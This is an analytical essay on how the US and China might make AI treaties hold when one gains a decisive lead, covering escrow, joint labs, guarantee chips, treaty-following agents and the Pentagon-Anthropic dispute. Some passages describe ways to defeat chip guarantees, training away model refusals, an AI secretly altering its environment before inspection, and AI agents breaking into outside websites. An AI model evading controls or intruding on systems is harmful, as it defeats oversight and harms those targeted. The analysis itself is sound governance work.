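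Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he said in the same interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general approved an air campaign and AI systems then chose 5,000 targets without anyone checking them, that would satisfy the second description but not the first. Until the two governments publish a shared text, each can choose the description that suits it.

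An oral promise can be legally binding. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to its foreign minister's spoken assurance to a Danish diplomat that Norway would not obstruct Denmark's claim to Greenland. But the court had a written record of what the minister said, and Norway did not deny it. The only description in the Shenzhen case is one side's, given by a finance minister on television, and there is no sign that either leader meant to create a legal obligation.

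Both militaries also have reasons to want a loose rule. According to Frudd, Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Waiting for a human to approve each decision would reduce that advantage.

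### Would China cheat on an AI agreement?

In July 2026 Dodge and Hochberg charged that Beijing would cheat on an AI agreement. China's conduct under other agreements partly supports this charge. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of commercial secrets. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups fell sharply, though the fall had begun a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. In January 2020 China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought none of the extra amount, although the pandemic explains part of the shortfall. China also rejected the binding award on the South China Sea.

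The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required China to stop producing a gas called CFC-11 by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions of the gas had been rising for several years, and others soon used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China. Private factories seem to have been responsible. The Chinese government closed illegal producers, and emissions fell. This suggests that China may correct a breach that outsiders can detect, at least when it gives up little by doing so.

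A breach is harder to judge when outsiders cannot confirm it. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device in 2020. China denied it, and the organisation that runs the global monitoring network said it had detected nothing at the time consistent with a nuclear weapon test. An accusation about a secret AI training run could easily end the same way, with a denial and no outside confirmation.

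China could make a similar charge against the United States. In 2018 Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. It was a political commitment, so the United States could leave without breaking a treaty, but Chinese officials might still expect a new president to drop an AI agreement.

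There is little evidence either way on AI itself. American complaints mostly concern smuggled chips, distillation, and attacks that use Chinese models. Some of this breaks American law or companies' terms of use, but China never promised the United States that it would prevent it. Most of China's promises on AI are so vague that they would be hard to break. Dodge and Hochberg may be right about a strict limit on training runs, where China would gain a lot by cheating and might not get caught. But the United States would have the same incentive, and China's poor record on trade or cyber theft does not show that only China would cheat.

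### Did their positions follow AI strength or changes of government?

The biggest change in American policy does not fit well with the idea that states reject limits as they grow stronger. Biden's government joined the Bletchley and Seoul agreements and signed the European convention. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and declined the Paris declaration three weeks later. The American lead looked unusually small at the time, because on the day Trump took office the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model roughly as good as the best OpenAI had released the previous autumn.

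The change of president is the simpler explanation, but a change in relative strength could also have contributed, since a country whose leaders think its lead is shrinking may refuse limits in order to stay ahead. The two changes came at almost the same time, so the record is not enough to fully separate their effects.

Neither explanation accounts for everything that followed. In February 2026 the same American government declined the document on military AI and, about two weeks later, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The gap with China could hardly have changed much in that time, but only the first document dealt with military power. That same year, AI agents from OpenAI broke into outside websites, including an Australian government portal. A shared fear of such incidents may have done more than any change in the gap to make the United States want a channel to Beijing.

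China had the same leader throughout this period, yet it joined some agreements and declined others. It usually joined broad agreements on civilian AI and declined detailed commitments on military AI. Its position on these military commitments did not obviously change when its models came closer to the American ones. The main exception is the Lima statement, which supported human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a decision China probably never wanted to delegate to AI.

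Trump argues that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China. After the Shenzhen meeting he said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. A government that believes this will see limits on its own AI as giving up power, even when its lead is only a few months. China risks less by calling for international rules while it is behind, because limits on the most advanced AI would restrain American companies first. If China took the lead, it would have the same reason to reject such rules as the United States has now.

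## Treaty terms and institutions meant to outlast a shift in power

The United States and China have so far avoided AI limits that would require them to give up much. If they ever agreed to such a limit, its terms would need to keep working after one of them gained a decisive lead, when L, the value of what other states can withdraw, would be close to zero. A term could still work if it reduced what the leading state could gain from a breach, made a breach more damaging to that state at home, or put something valuable beyond its reach. A term could also prevent any party from gaining a decisive lead.

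### Obligations performed before the lead exists

The parties might require the state that is pulling ahead to meet its obligations early, since it cannot break a promise it has already kept. It could, for instance, dismantle some of its own weapons or help its rivals protect their power grids and missile submarines.

Carrying out treaty obligations early restrains the leading state later only if it changes what the state can do, because resources already spent give it no reason to hold back. Suppose the state would gain 10 from a successful attack on a rival and lose 5 from a failed one. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the attack is worth 8.5 on average. If early help with the rival's defences had cut that chance to 40 per cent, the attack would be worth only 1, and modest opposition at home might prevent it.

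Destroying equipment can have a similar effect if it takes years to replace. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider doing the same with AI hardware. They think that if the parties dismantled their AI chips and the supply chain for them, a state that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose a milder plan so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI.

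New technology can undo the benefits of performing treaty obligations early. Defences that would stop the AI systems of 2027 may be useless against those of 2032. A state also cannot destroy its scientists' knowledge.

### Assets held by someone else

Suppose a state would gain 10 by breaking a treaty and lose 8 from reduced cooperation and trouble at home. It would break the treaty. But if it would also forfeit assets that a third party holds in escrow, it would do better to keep the treaty if those assets were worth more than 2.

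If AI doubled the gain every year while the other costs stayed at 8, the stake would have to exceed 12 after one year, 32 after two and 72 after three. A stake of 3, which looked safe at signing, would be too small within two months. Even a stake that doubled along with the gain would fail, because after a year it would be worth 6, and 6 plus 8 is less than the gain of 20. To be safe at any level of growth, a stake must be worth at least as much as the gain from breach.

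Patell and Guest suggest that the state could add to the stake as its economy grew, or deposit things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Artefacts seem unlikely to deter a government that hopes to dominate the world. A rising stake is more plausible, but the state might break its promise to make further deposits. Under the 1981 agreement that freed the American hostages in Tehran, Iran had to keep at least $500 million in an account for paying American claims. Claimants received more than $2 billion, but from late 1992 Iran did not top up the account as required.

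The parties must also decide when the state gets its assets back. If they choose a fixed date, the state can wait until then and break its promise the next day. One solution is to choose assets that the state can use while they are in escrow. Patell and Guest suggest that the state could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the state attacked another, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The planned American data centers in Abu Dhabi would put chips abroad in this way, but the United Arab Emirates relies on American protection and might not dare to do so.

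A state with a decisive lead might also take its assets back by force. Patell and Guest point out that if the host could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack on another country, the leading state would have to strike both countries at once. That is harder than attacking one country, but a state with a decisive AI lead could probably do it.

### Joint control of the most capable systems

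The parties could instead agree that no single state would own the most powerful AI. Scholefield and colleagues review several such proposals. In one, a joint laboratory would develop any model that took more than 10²³ operations to train, and nobody could develop one that took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵. Another would give a multinational consortium the sole right to build models above 10²⁴ operations.

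A member that wanted to use the joint system against the others would first have to seize it or build its own. If the laboratory's computers and staff were all in one country, that country's police could quickly take them over. The members could spread the computers across several countries and require most members to approve each major use, but they would also need a technical way to stop any member from using the system alone.

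Anglo-American cooperation on the atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised to work on the bomb together and not to use it against anyone without each other's consent. A year later Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war. Most of the factories and laboratories, however, were in the United States, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most sharing of atomic information. Many members did not know about the wartime promises, which were secret. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948. But British scientists had learned enough from the joint project to help Britain test its own bomb in 1952. A joint AI laboratory might similarly leave its weaker members better able to catch up, even if the strongest one expelled them.

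Finke doubts that states would create a global AI project, because it would need coordination that may be unprecedented and could become powerful compared with any of its members. He also notes that if the limits on AI could end only once a particular state joined the project, that state could keep them in force by staying out.

### Giving groups at home a stake

A treaty could raise D, the loss at home, by letting powerful people in the leading state profit from it. It might give the state's AI companies licences to sell approved systems in every member country, or pay its citizens a yearly share of the revenue. A government that broke the treaty would then be taking those benefits away from investors and voters.

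Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, and cutting it is very unpopular. But in 2016, when the state was short of money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the payment. A government could break an AI treaty more easily, because it could use its gains to compensate the companies harmed by the breach. If the breach earned the government $10 billion and cost the companies $4 billion, it could compensate them in full and keep $6 billion.

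However, the companies and voters might not trust the government to pay. If AI let a small group of leaders rule without the support of companies or voters, those leaders could keep everything. People who understood this would have a reason to defend the treaty that mattered far more to them than the dividend. They would need to act while the government still needed them, but the danger might not be obvious until it was too late.

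Foreign customers are also a weak source of these benefits. If the companies' profits come from sales abroad, other states can cut off those sales, and an economy that outgrew the rest of the world would depend on them less each year. Benefits from a fund inside the leading state would last longer, but its government could seize the fund more easily.

### Limits that keep the parties close together

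The devices above are meant to restrain a state that already has a decisive lead. The parties could also limit their AI programs so that no state gains such a lead. Each would then keep enough power to punish the others, and L would stay high. Patell and Guest mention this balance of capabilities as an alternative to their own proposals, but do not examine it in detail.

The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain equal tonnage in battleships and Japan about three-fifths as much. A navy that exceeded its share would need years to build the extra ships, and the others could build more in the meantime. The treaty slowed the battleship race for over a decade, but navies built more cruisers, whose number it did not limit, and some parties broke its limits on ship size.

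An AI treaty needs the same kind of delay. Suppose a state that broke the limits would take 12 months to gain a decisive lead. If its rivals would notice after three months and need six more to catch up or stop it, the limits could hold. If AI progress cut the 12 months to six, the rivals would be too late.

A cap on computing power alone would not keep the parties level, because some would have better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a seven-month lead came entirely from better algorithms, the state behind would need about 1.9 times as much computing power to match the leader. The treaty could allow it that much, but the leading government would have trouble persuading its voters to accept a lower cap than its rival's. Even then, a single discovery could upset the balance.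 By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms as well. Compliance would be much harder to check, since a few people with ordinary computers could do some of this research.

### Writing the limits into domestic law

Unlike the other devices, domestic law does not weaken when foreign states do. Each party could make breaching the treaty a crime, require its legislature to approve certain uses of AI, and let its courts stop any of those uses that lack approval.

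Much would depend on whether legislators knew what their government was doing. An American president must normally tell the intelligence committees in Congress about a covert action before it begins, but Patell and Guest describe several exceptions. In extraordinary circumstances the president can tell only eight congressional leaders, or tell nobody in advance and inform the committees later "in a timely fashion". Presidents and Congress have interpreted that phrase differently. Only a few members of Congress and staff are told about the most secret weapons programs. Patell and Guest suggest setting a fixed deadline for reports on covert action and removing the special secrecy for weapons derived from AI. These changes would make it harder for a president to use a decisive lead before anyone at home could object.

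A government can still reinterpret the law. Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war and bars Japan from ever maintaining armed forces. Japan has had Self-Defense Forces since 1954, and in 2014 the cabinet decided they could also help defend an ally under attack. The article has nevertheless made Japanese governments more cautious for decades, partly because many voters care about it. A new statute on AI would lack that public attachment, and a later legislature could repeal it by a simple majority. An executive order would be even weaker, because the next president could revoke it on taking office.

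### Who decides when the limits end?

Most governments would accept strict limits on AI only if they expected the limits to end. Finke examined eight earlier regimes: the START, Washington and ABM treaties on arms, two treaties on nuclear weapons in general, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the ozone treaties. None has a clause that ends the whole treaty once a particular goal is achieved. They mostly describe how a party may leave if the goal has not been met. A few had time limits, such as START's 15 years.

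Finke proposes a different approach, drawn from the ozone treaties. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states mainly committed to research, and they agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would reverse this order for AI. Limits on training would apply from the start, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe harm to society. After five years the parties would vote on the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limits for another two years or end them.

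States might understandably prefer this to a permanent ban. Nobody yet knows how to tell when advanced AI has become safe, and Finke finds a weakness in every simple test. If the limits ended after a period without AI accidents, for example, someone who wanted to keep them could cause an accident. If they ended on a known date, companies could spend the years beforehand preparing to race.

The vote after five years is a problem if one party has pulled ahead by then. If that party expects to win a race that starts when the limits end, it can reject the organisation's proposed conditions, refuse an extension, and begin training without having broken any promise. A state that has fallen behind might reject reasonable conditions to keep the limits. Finke suggests that the consent of some parties might be enough to move to the next phase. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let a majority decide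 whether to extend it after its first 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. With a similar rule, a leading state could not end an AI treaty by voting against an extension. It would have to leave or break the treaty openly, which officials at home might find harder to support.

Finke thinks a larger lead would allow treaty terms that track the real danger more closely, even if they were harder to verify. But he assumes that the leading state mainly wants to reduce risk. If it mainly wanted to win, a larger lead would give it more reason to insist on an early end to the treaty.

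### A draft treaty, and what happens if the strongest party defects

Scher and his coauthors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Within 120 days, each party would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities open to inspection. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies), an earlier version, admits that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

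If the United States signed this treaty and later decided to build superintelligence, it would probably have to expel the Chinese inspectors who, under the draft, must be present to approve larger training runs. Expelling them would warn China at once. If the United States used a secret site instead, China could ask for a special inspection, but an Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. The council's first two members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The council also needs consensus to call for sanctions or order a party to give up hardware. The formal procedure would therefore work only against weaker countries, not against the two states most likely to gain a decisive lead.

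The draft addresses this problem by allowing parties to use force. Under Article XII, a party with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. The party taking action should try measures such as sanctions first unless time is short. It does not need the council's permission, though the council reviews the action afterwards, and the other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured response. The draft bases this power on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Many states deny that this right covers attacks to stop a threat that is not yet imminent, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

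A strike would have to come quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At the same speed per chip, a data center with 100,000 H100s would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in under three hours and a thousand times that limit in about 16 weeks. Moving chips into known facilities would make them easier to find and destroy, but they would still be on the defector's territory and behind its air defenses.

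Scher and colleagues are optimistic that inspection and the will to enforce the treaty would stop "rogue states". Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack and the air strikes of June 2025 on Iran's nuclear sites. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas attacking American or Chinese data centers would risk nuclear war. The draft treaty's threat of force, like any threat of preventive war, would also deter a defector only until the defector had a decisive lead.

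They would reply that no sane government would defect, since it would die along with everyone else. They call the advantage of cheating illusory. If governments came to believe this, g would be negative and the treaty would need little enforcement. But like Katzke and Futerman's case against racing, this argument fails if a government is confident that it can control superintelligence, and its own AI researchers might tell it that it can.

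### Would a state that expects to win agree?

A state that expects a decisive lead has a reason to refuse all these terms, since they would take away much of what it hopes to gain. The usual reply is that states should agree early, while none can be sure of leading.

Suppose a government values a decisive lead for itself at 20, a decisive lead for its rival at −80, and a treaty that prevents both at 0. If it thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning the race, racing is worth 12 minus 32, or −20, so it should sign. It should refuse only if it thinks its chance is above 80 per cent. Two governments with these values would both sign over a wide range of odds, but if each were overconfident and put its own chance at 85 per cent, neither would. A government that instead valued victory at 80 and defeat at −20 would race if it thought its chance was above 20 per cent.

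History gives this reply some support. In 1921 the United States could probably have outbuilt the British navy, but it offered Britain equal naval strength because Congress did not want to pay for a race. In 1972 it accepted limits on missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty even though its technology was more advanced, partly because it expected the Soviet Union to respond by building more missiles. It left the treaty in 2002, when Russia was much weaker.

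An offer from the leading state can also fail because other states distrust that state. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic activities. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building its own bomb, wanted the American bombs destroyed first. Each side wanted the other to accept the greater risk, and they never agreed.

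Even if uncertainty about who will lead persuades states to sign a treaty, it will not keep them in it once they know who is ahead. A government that put its chances of leading at 60 per cent in 2027 may put them at 95 per cent in 2031. Early agreement is therefore most useful for terms that take effect before the leader is known, such as helping a rival with its defences, dispersing chips abroad, or setting limits that keep the parties level. It is much less useful for a promise to share power later.

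Delaying a treaty also carries risks. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a dangerous model, a treaty would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Secret data centers would also become more likely as governments realized how important AI was. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, a project that took 10,000 hidden chips in 2027 would take about 370 in 2030.

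## Building compliance into chips and AI systems

Most treaty terms leave a leading state able to break its promise and are meant only to make it worse off if it does. A foreclosure guarantee would make the forbidden act impossible. If the guarantee worked, it would not matter how much the state could gain from a breach or whether anyone could punish it.

Patell and Guest describe two ways to build such a guarantee into AI. Suppose a government promises never to shut down another country's power grid. It could build AI systems that are unable to attack power grids, or systems that are able to but refuse every order to do it. The first is hard because an AI system that is very good at programming will probably also be good at breaking into computers, so developers would have to remove an ability they never intended to create. The second is hard because users often get AI models to do things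 that the developers tried to prevent.

### How a chip could enforce a rule

A hardware-enabled guarantee is a mechanism in or around AI chips that enforces a limit on their use or proves that the limit was followed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could check it against a set of rules.

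Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 5 units of computing power. The guarantee processors would count the computation on each chip and exchange signed messages to add up the total across thousands of chips. If the owner tried to go beyond 5 units, the chips would stop working on the run. The processors could also certify to a foreign government that a run had stayed under the cap, without revealing the exact total or how the model works.

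This would require two sets of cryptographic keys. Each device would sign its certificates with a private key that its owner could not read. The states in the agreement would hold the second set, which would be used to change the rules. A change would take effect only after certain states, or a large majority, had signed it. Devices might have to install a signed update every three months or stop working. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that rules with time limits need a reliable clock. Otherwise an owner could turn the clock back and keep using an expired permission.

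If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could no longer produce certificates. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. If the device only erased its keys, the owner might still be able to use the chip, and a state that has decided to break a treaty does not need certificates.

In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of this was feasible, but thought it could take several years to develop strong enough physical security and verification methods. They expected American export controls to create early demand. A month later, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the export rule they had in mind.

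States would also have to trust each other's devices. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, although Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that every device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each of two rival blocs, and lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors could also test one finished device in every thousand, which would give them a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Their chance of catching a batch of 100 would be less than 10 per cent, and a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model.

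### Balance of power or sovereignty

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of guarantee that such chips could support. A balance of power guarantee stops any state from getting too far ahead in AI. A sovereignty guarantee lets a state get ahead but stops it from using its lead to threaten other states' independence.

Guarantee processors could help preserve a balance in ways that an ordinary treaty could not. The leading state could put its best model on secure chips that a rival controls. The rival could then use the model privately, but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. The leading state could not take the model back, but it would have to keep sharing new ones, or the rival's access would soon be of little use.

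States could also give each other a veto over the use of many of their chips. Each bloc would issue temporary operating licences for the other's chips and could refuse to renew them. This would keep L, the value of what other states can withdraw, high even for a state with much better AI. Aarne and Petrie expect that states would rarely use the veto, but that it would help states that are behind negotiate for slower development or shared technology.

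Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leading state might promise not to develop technology that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, such as very advanced missile defences, and not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons for attack. Guarantee processors could perhaps certify that the AI in its military drones refuses to take part in an offensive, though Aarne and Petrie count this among their most speculative ideas. Nobody can list every future invention that might threaten a nuclear deterrent, and by the time an unexpected one appeared, weaker states might have too little leverage to demand a new limit. Aarne and Petrie therefore think weaker states may push early for a balance of power guarantee, while the leading state would much prefer to guarantee sovereignty and keep its economic advantage.

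Petrie and colleagues also estimate when major powers would stay in an agreement based on these chips. In their model, the agreement is stable if a state that defected would have at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, racing carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning were worth at most about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance. A simple calculation gives similar limits. Suppose a state values the existing balance at 1, winning at 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe at 0. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so the state is almost indifferent between racing and staying in the agreement. With a 95 per cent chance of winning, racing would be worth about 1.28, and the state would defect if it could. A state close to a decisive lead would therefore have the strongest reason to look for ways around the chips' rules.

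### AI agents that refuse to breach a treaty

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose building the limit into the AI agent. The agent would carry out its government's instructions but refuse to do anything that would breach a specified treaty. The parties would write this treaty partly as a reference text for their agents. It might forbid attacks on other parties' critical infrastructure, for example, or support for coups against their governments. If an official asked an agent to find weak points in a foreign power grid, the agent would have to decide whether the request was part of a forbidden attack.

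The agent could interpret the treaty under the Vienna Convention's rules, which give words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, or the parties could write special rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal for disputes. Either way, the agent would depend on its operators for many of the facts. A government could falsely tell it that the other state had attacked first, or divide an operation into 50 tasks that each looked harmless. Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents may eventually write and interpret the laws that are supposed to control them.

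Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that a state that deploys an AI agent should be legally responsible for what the agent does. They would establish this by updating how lawyers interpret the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, without making AI agents legal persons. The state could then not escape responsibility by blaming a breach on its AI, but if it had a decisive lead, it could still refuse to pay compensation.

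Treaty-following agents might spare other states from monitoring everything a government told its AI to do, but those states would need proof that the agents refused forbidden orders and that the government was not using other agents. Guarantee processors could provide part of this proof by certifying which model was running. But Patell and Guest point out that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can cheaply train away its refusals, so a test of the model is weak evidence of how it will behave two months later. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that even an AI system that opened itself to inspection might secretly have changed something in its environment beforehand.

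Some military AI already draws on international law. The American company Scale AI has marketed a model called Defense Llama as trained on data that includes the laws of war. But such training does not ensure that a model will refuse requests to break those laws.

### Writing sovereignty into model specifications

A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer wants its AI model to behave. Patell and Guest suggest that American developers could include respect for other countries' sovereignty in theirs, since the United States has already promised this in the UN Charter. Even if the government could easily remove the principle, including it would give other states some evidence of American intentions. That evidence would be stronger if changes to the principle required a public process and few officials had access to versions of the model without it. To turn the principle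 into a foreclosure guarantee, developers would have to make every American AI system follow it, whatever its operators wanted.

Middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea could demand limits like these while the United States still needed their technology and military help. They could ask to see the specifications of the models the American government uses, and insist that its military AI obey international law. If the United States did not want to attack them, it would give up little by agreeing. But their leverage would shrink as the American lead grew, so they would have to make the demand early.

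Other states would also find it hard to get a limit that Washington could never undo. An AI enforcing such a limit would have to keep protecting them even if the American government tried to retrain it, replace it, or bomb the data centers where it ran. To withstand that, it would need more power than the government, and few American voters would accept that.

### Defensive weapons and automatic penalties

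The engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields in *Engines of Creation* (1986). These are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use, such as an interceptor that can fire only after it detects an attack. Patell and Guest think active shields would have to make up much of a country's arsenal, because the country could still attack with its other weapons.

The owner of an active shield would have a reason to fake an attack so that it could use the shield offensively, and an enemy would have a reason to hide a real attack so that the shield stayed locked. Simpler limits might be more reliable. Making a missile disable itself over a rival's territory requires only its location, whereas preventing a weapon from striking first requires determining who started the war. Locks on nuclear weapons already prevent unauthorised use by individual officers, but their government can still order a launch.

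Automatic degradation would instead damage a state's own assets if that state attacked first, for example by cutting the power to its military data centers. Patell and Guest compare this to the UN Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran, under which sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. The sanctions formally returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A technical mechanism would not depend on governments to apply the penalty, but a false alarm could cripple a country that had done nothing wrong. If the chance of a false alarm were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be 26 per cent. The parties could make the damage temporary, but that would weaken the penalty.

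### Ways around a guarantee

Patell and Guest note that rivals would have to confirm that the AI systems they know about are safe and that there are no others. The second is harder to prove. A government could report some chips as lost and move them to a secret data center. If the chips only certified how their owner used them, they would work normally there. Chips with built-in rules would still block forbidden work, but the state might also have older chips without guarantee processors.

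A state that can make its own chips could also start producing unrestricted ones. Petrie and colleagues accept that such a state could gradually leave even their strictest kind of agreement. In 2026 the United States still depends on Taiwan for most advanced chips, so foreign suppliers could help detect or block such a departure. They could no longer do so once the leading state was economically independent.

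AI systems also help to build their successors, so a guarantee would last only if each system refused to help build a successor that lacked it. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of preserving the guarantee, the chance that it survived 20 generations would be about 36 per cent. Active shields and automatic degradation have the same weakness, since a state could build new weapons or AI systems without the restrictions.

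Even an AI system that never took part in an attack could produce inventions that made one possible. Scientists might ask it to design a better sensor for tracking whales, and the navy could later use the sensor to find submarines without any help from AI. To prevent this, the system would have to refuse to help with a lot of useful research.

The leading state would usually physically control the chips. It could spend years looking for a way into the enclosures, with help from its own AI, and in a war it could swap the chips in its drones for unrestricted ones. It might also force other governments to approve new rules. If a rule change needed signatures from four of five states, a state that could overthrow the other four governments could probably get the three signatures it lacked. Still, a guarantee that took two years to defeat would be valuable if rivals noticed the attempt while they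 could still respond.

### Verification technology in 2026

Current technology cannot support most of these proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most mechanisms that are already highly feasible only monitor chips or help officials enforce rules. It also finds that the mechanisms most necessary for verifying a treaty are still in research and development. These include meters on chips that measure computation, methods of proving how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches.

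Checking a chip's location is more practical. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which trusted servers send a message to a chip and measure how long it takes to reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could help show that a chip is still in the region its owner declared, but not what it is computing. The paper's methods are meant to detect violations and cannot enforce compliance by themselves.

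*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements. It covers technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, which might matter more to a state with a large lead. It also excludes consumer graphics chips, so it leaves open whether a state could use them to break an agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that evaders could use research on verification as a guide.

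### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute gives some evidence of how the US government would react to an AI model that refused its orders. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That September the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports.

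On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported that the military was still using Anthropic's model Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran.

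The courts disagreed about the label, which the Pentagon had imposed under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that one version was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the majority pointed to Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but said the law depended on its actions rather than its motives.

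In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request.

The dispute is a bad sign for treaty-following AI. The government treated restrictions built into a model as a threat to national security, although the United States was only months ahead of China and had other AI suppliers. Judge Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government, but neither court required the military to use a model that might refuse its orders.

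But the government objected partly because a private company had set the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also accepted that the military should make operational decisions. A treaty limit that the government itself had agreed to would not raise the same objection, at least until a new president took office. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so it could in principle accept an agent that refused only unlawful orders. But it would probably want its own lawyers, not the agent, to decide what was lawful.

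### The risk of locking in bad rules

A guarantee strong enough to bind a leading state would also bind it to any mistakes in the rules. If AI agents could never violate another state's sovereignty, they might refuse to help stop a genocide. Patell and Guest warn that people could use the technology behind such a guarantee to lock in malicious principles. The technology might also prevent developers from correcting an AI system that began to behave dangerously.

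Petrie and colleagues would therefore let states update the rules. They acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computing power could lead to serious abuse, and suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule. But then any one of those states could stop the others from correcting a bad rule. Aarne and Petrie suggest a baseline set of rules as a fallback, which would also serve as a kind of bill of rights.

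States could instead agree that a guarantee would expire after, say, 15 years. This would limit the harm from a bad rule and give rivals time to catch up or strengthen their defences. If they did neither, the leading state would be free to use its lead against them once the guarantee ended.
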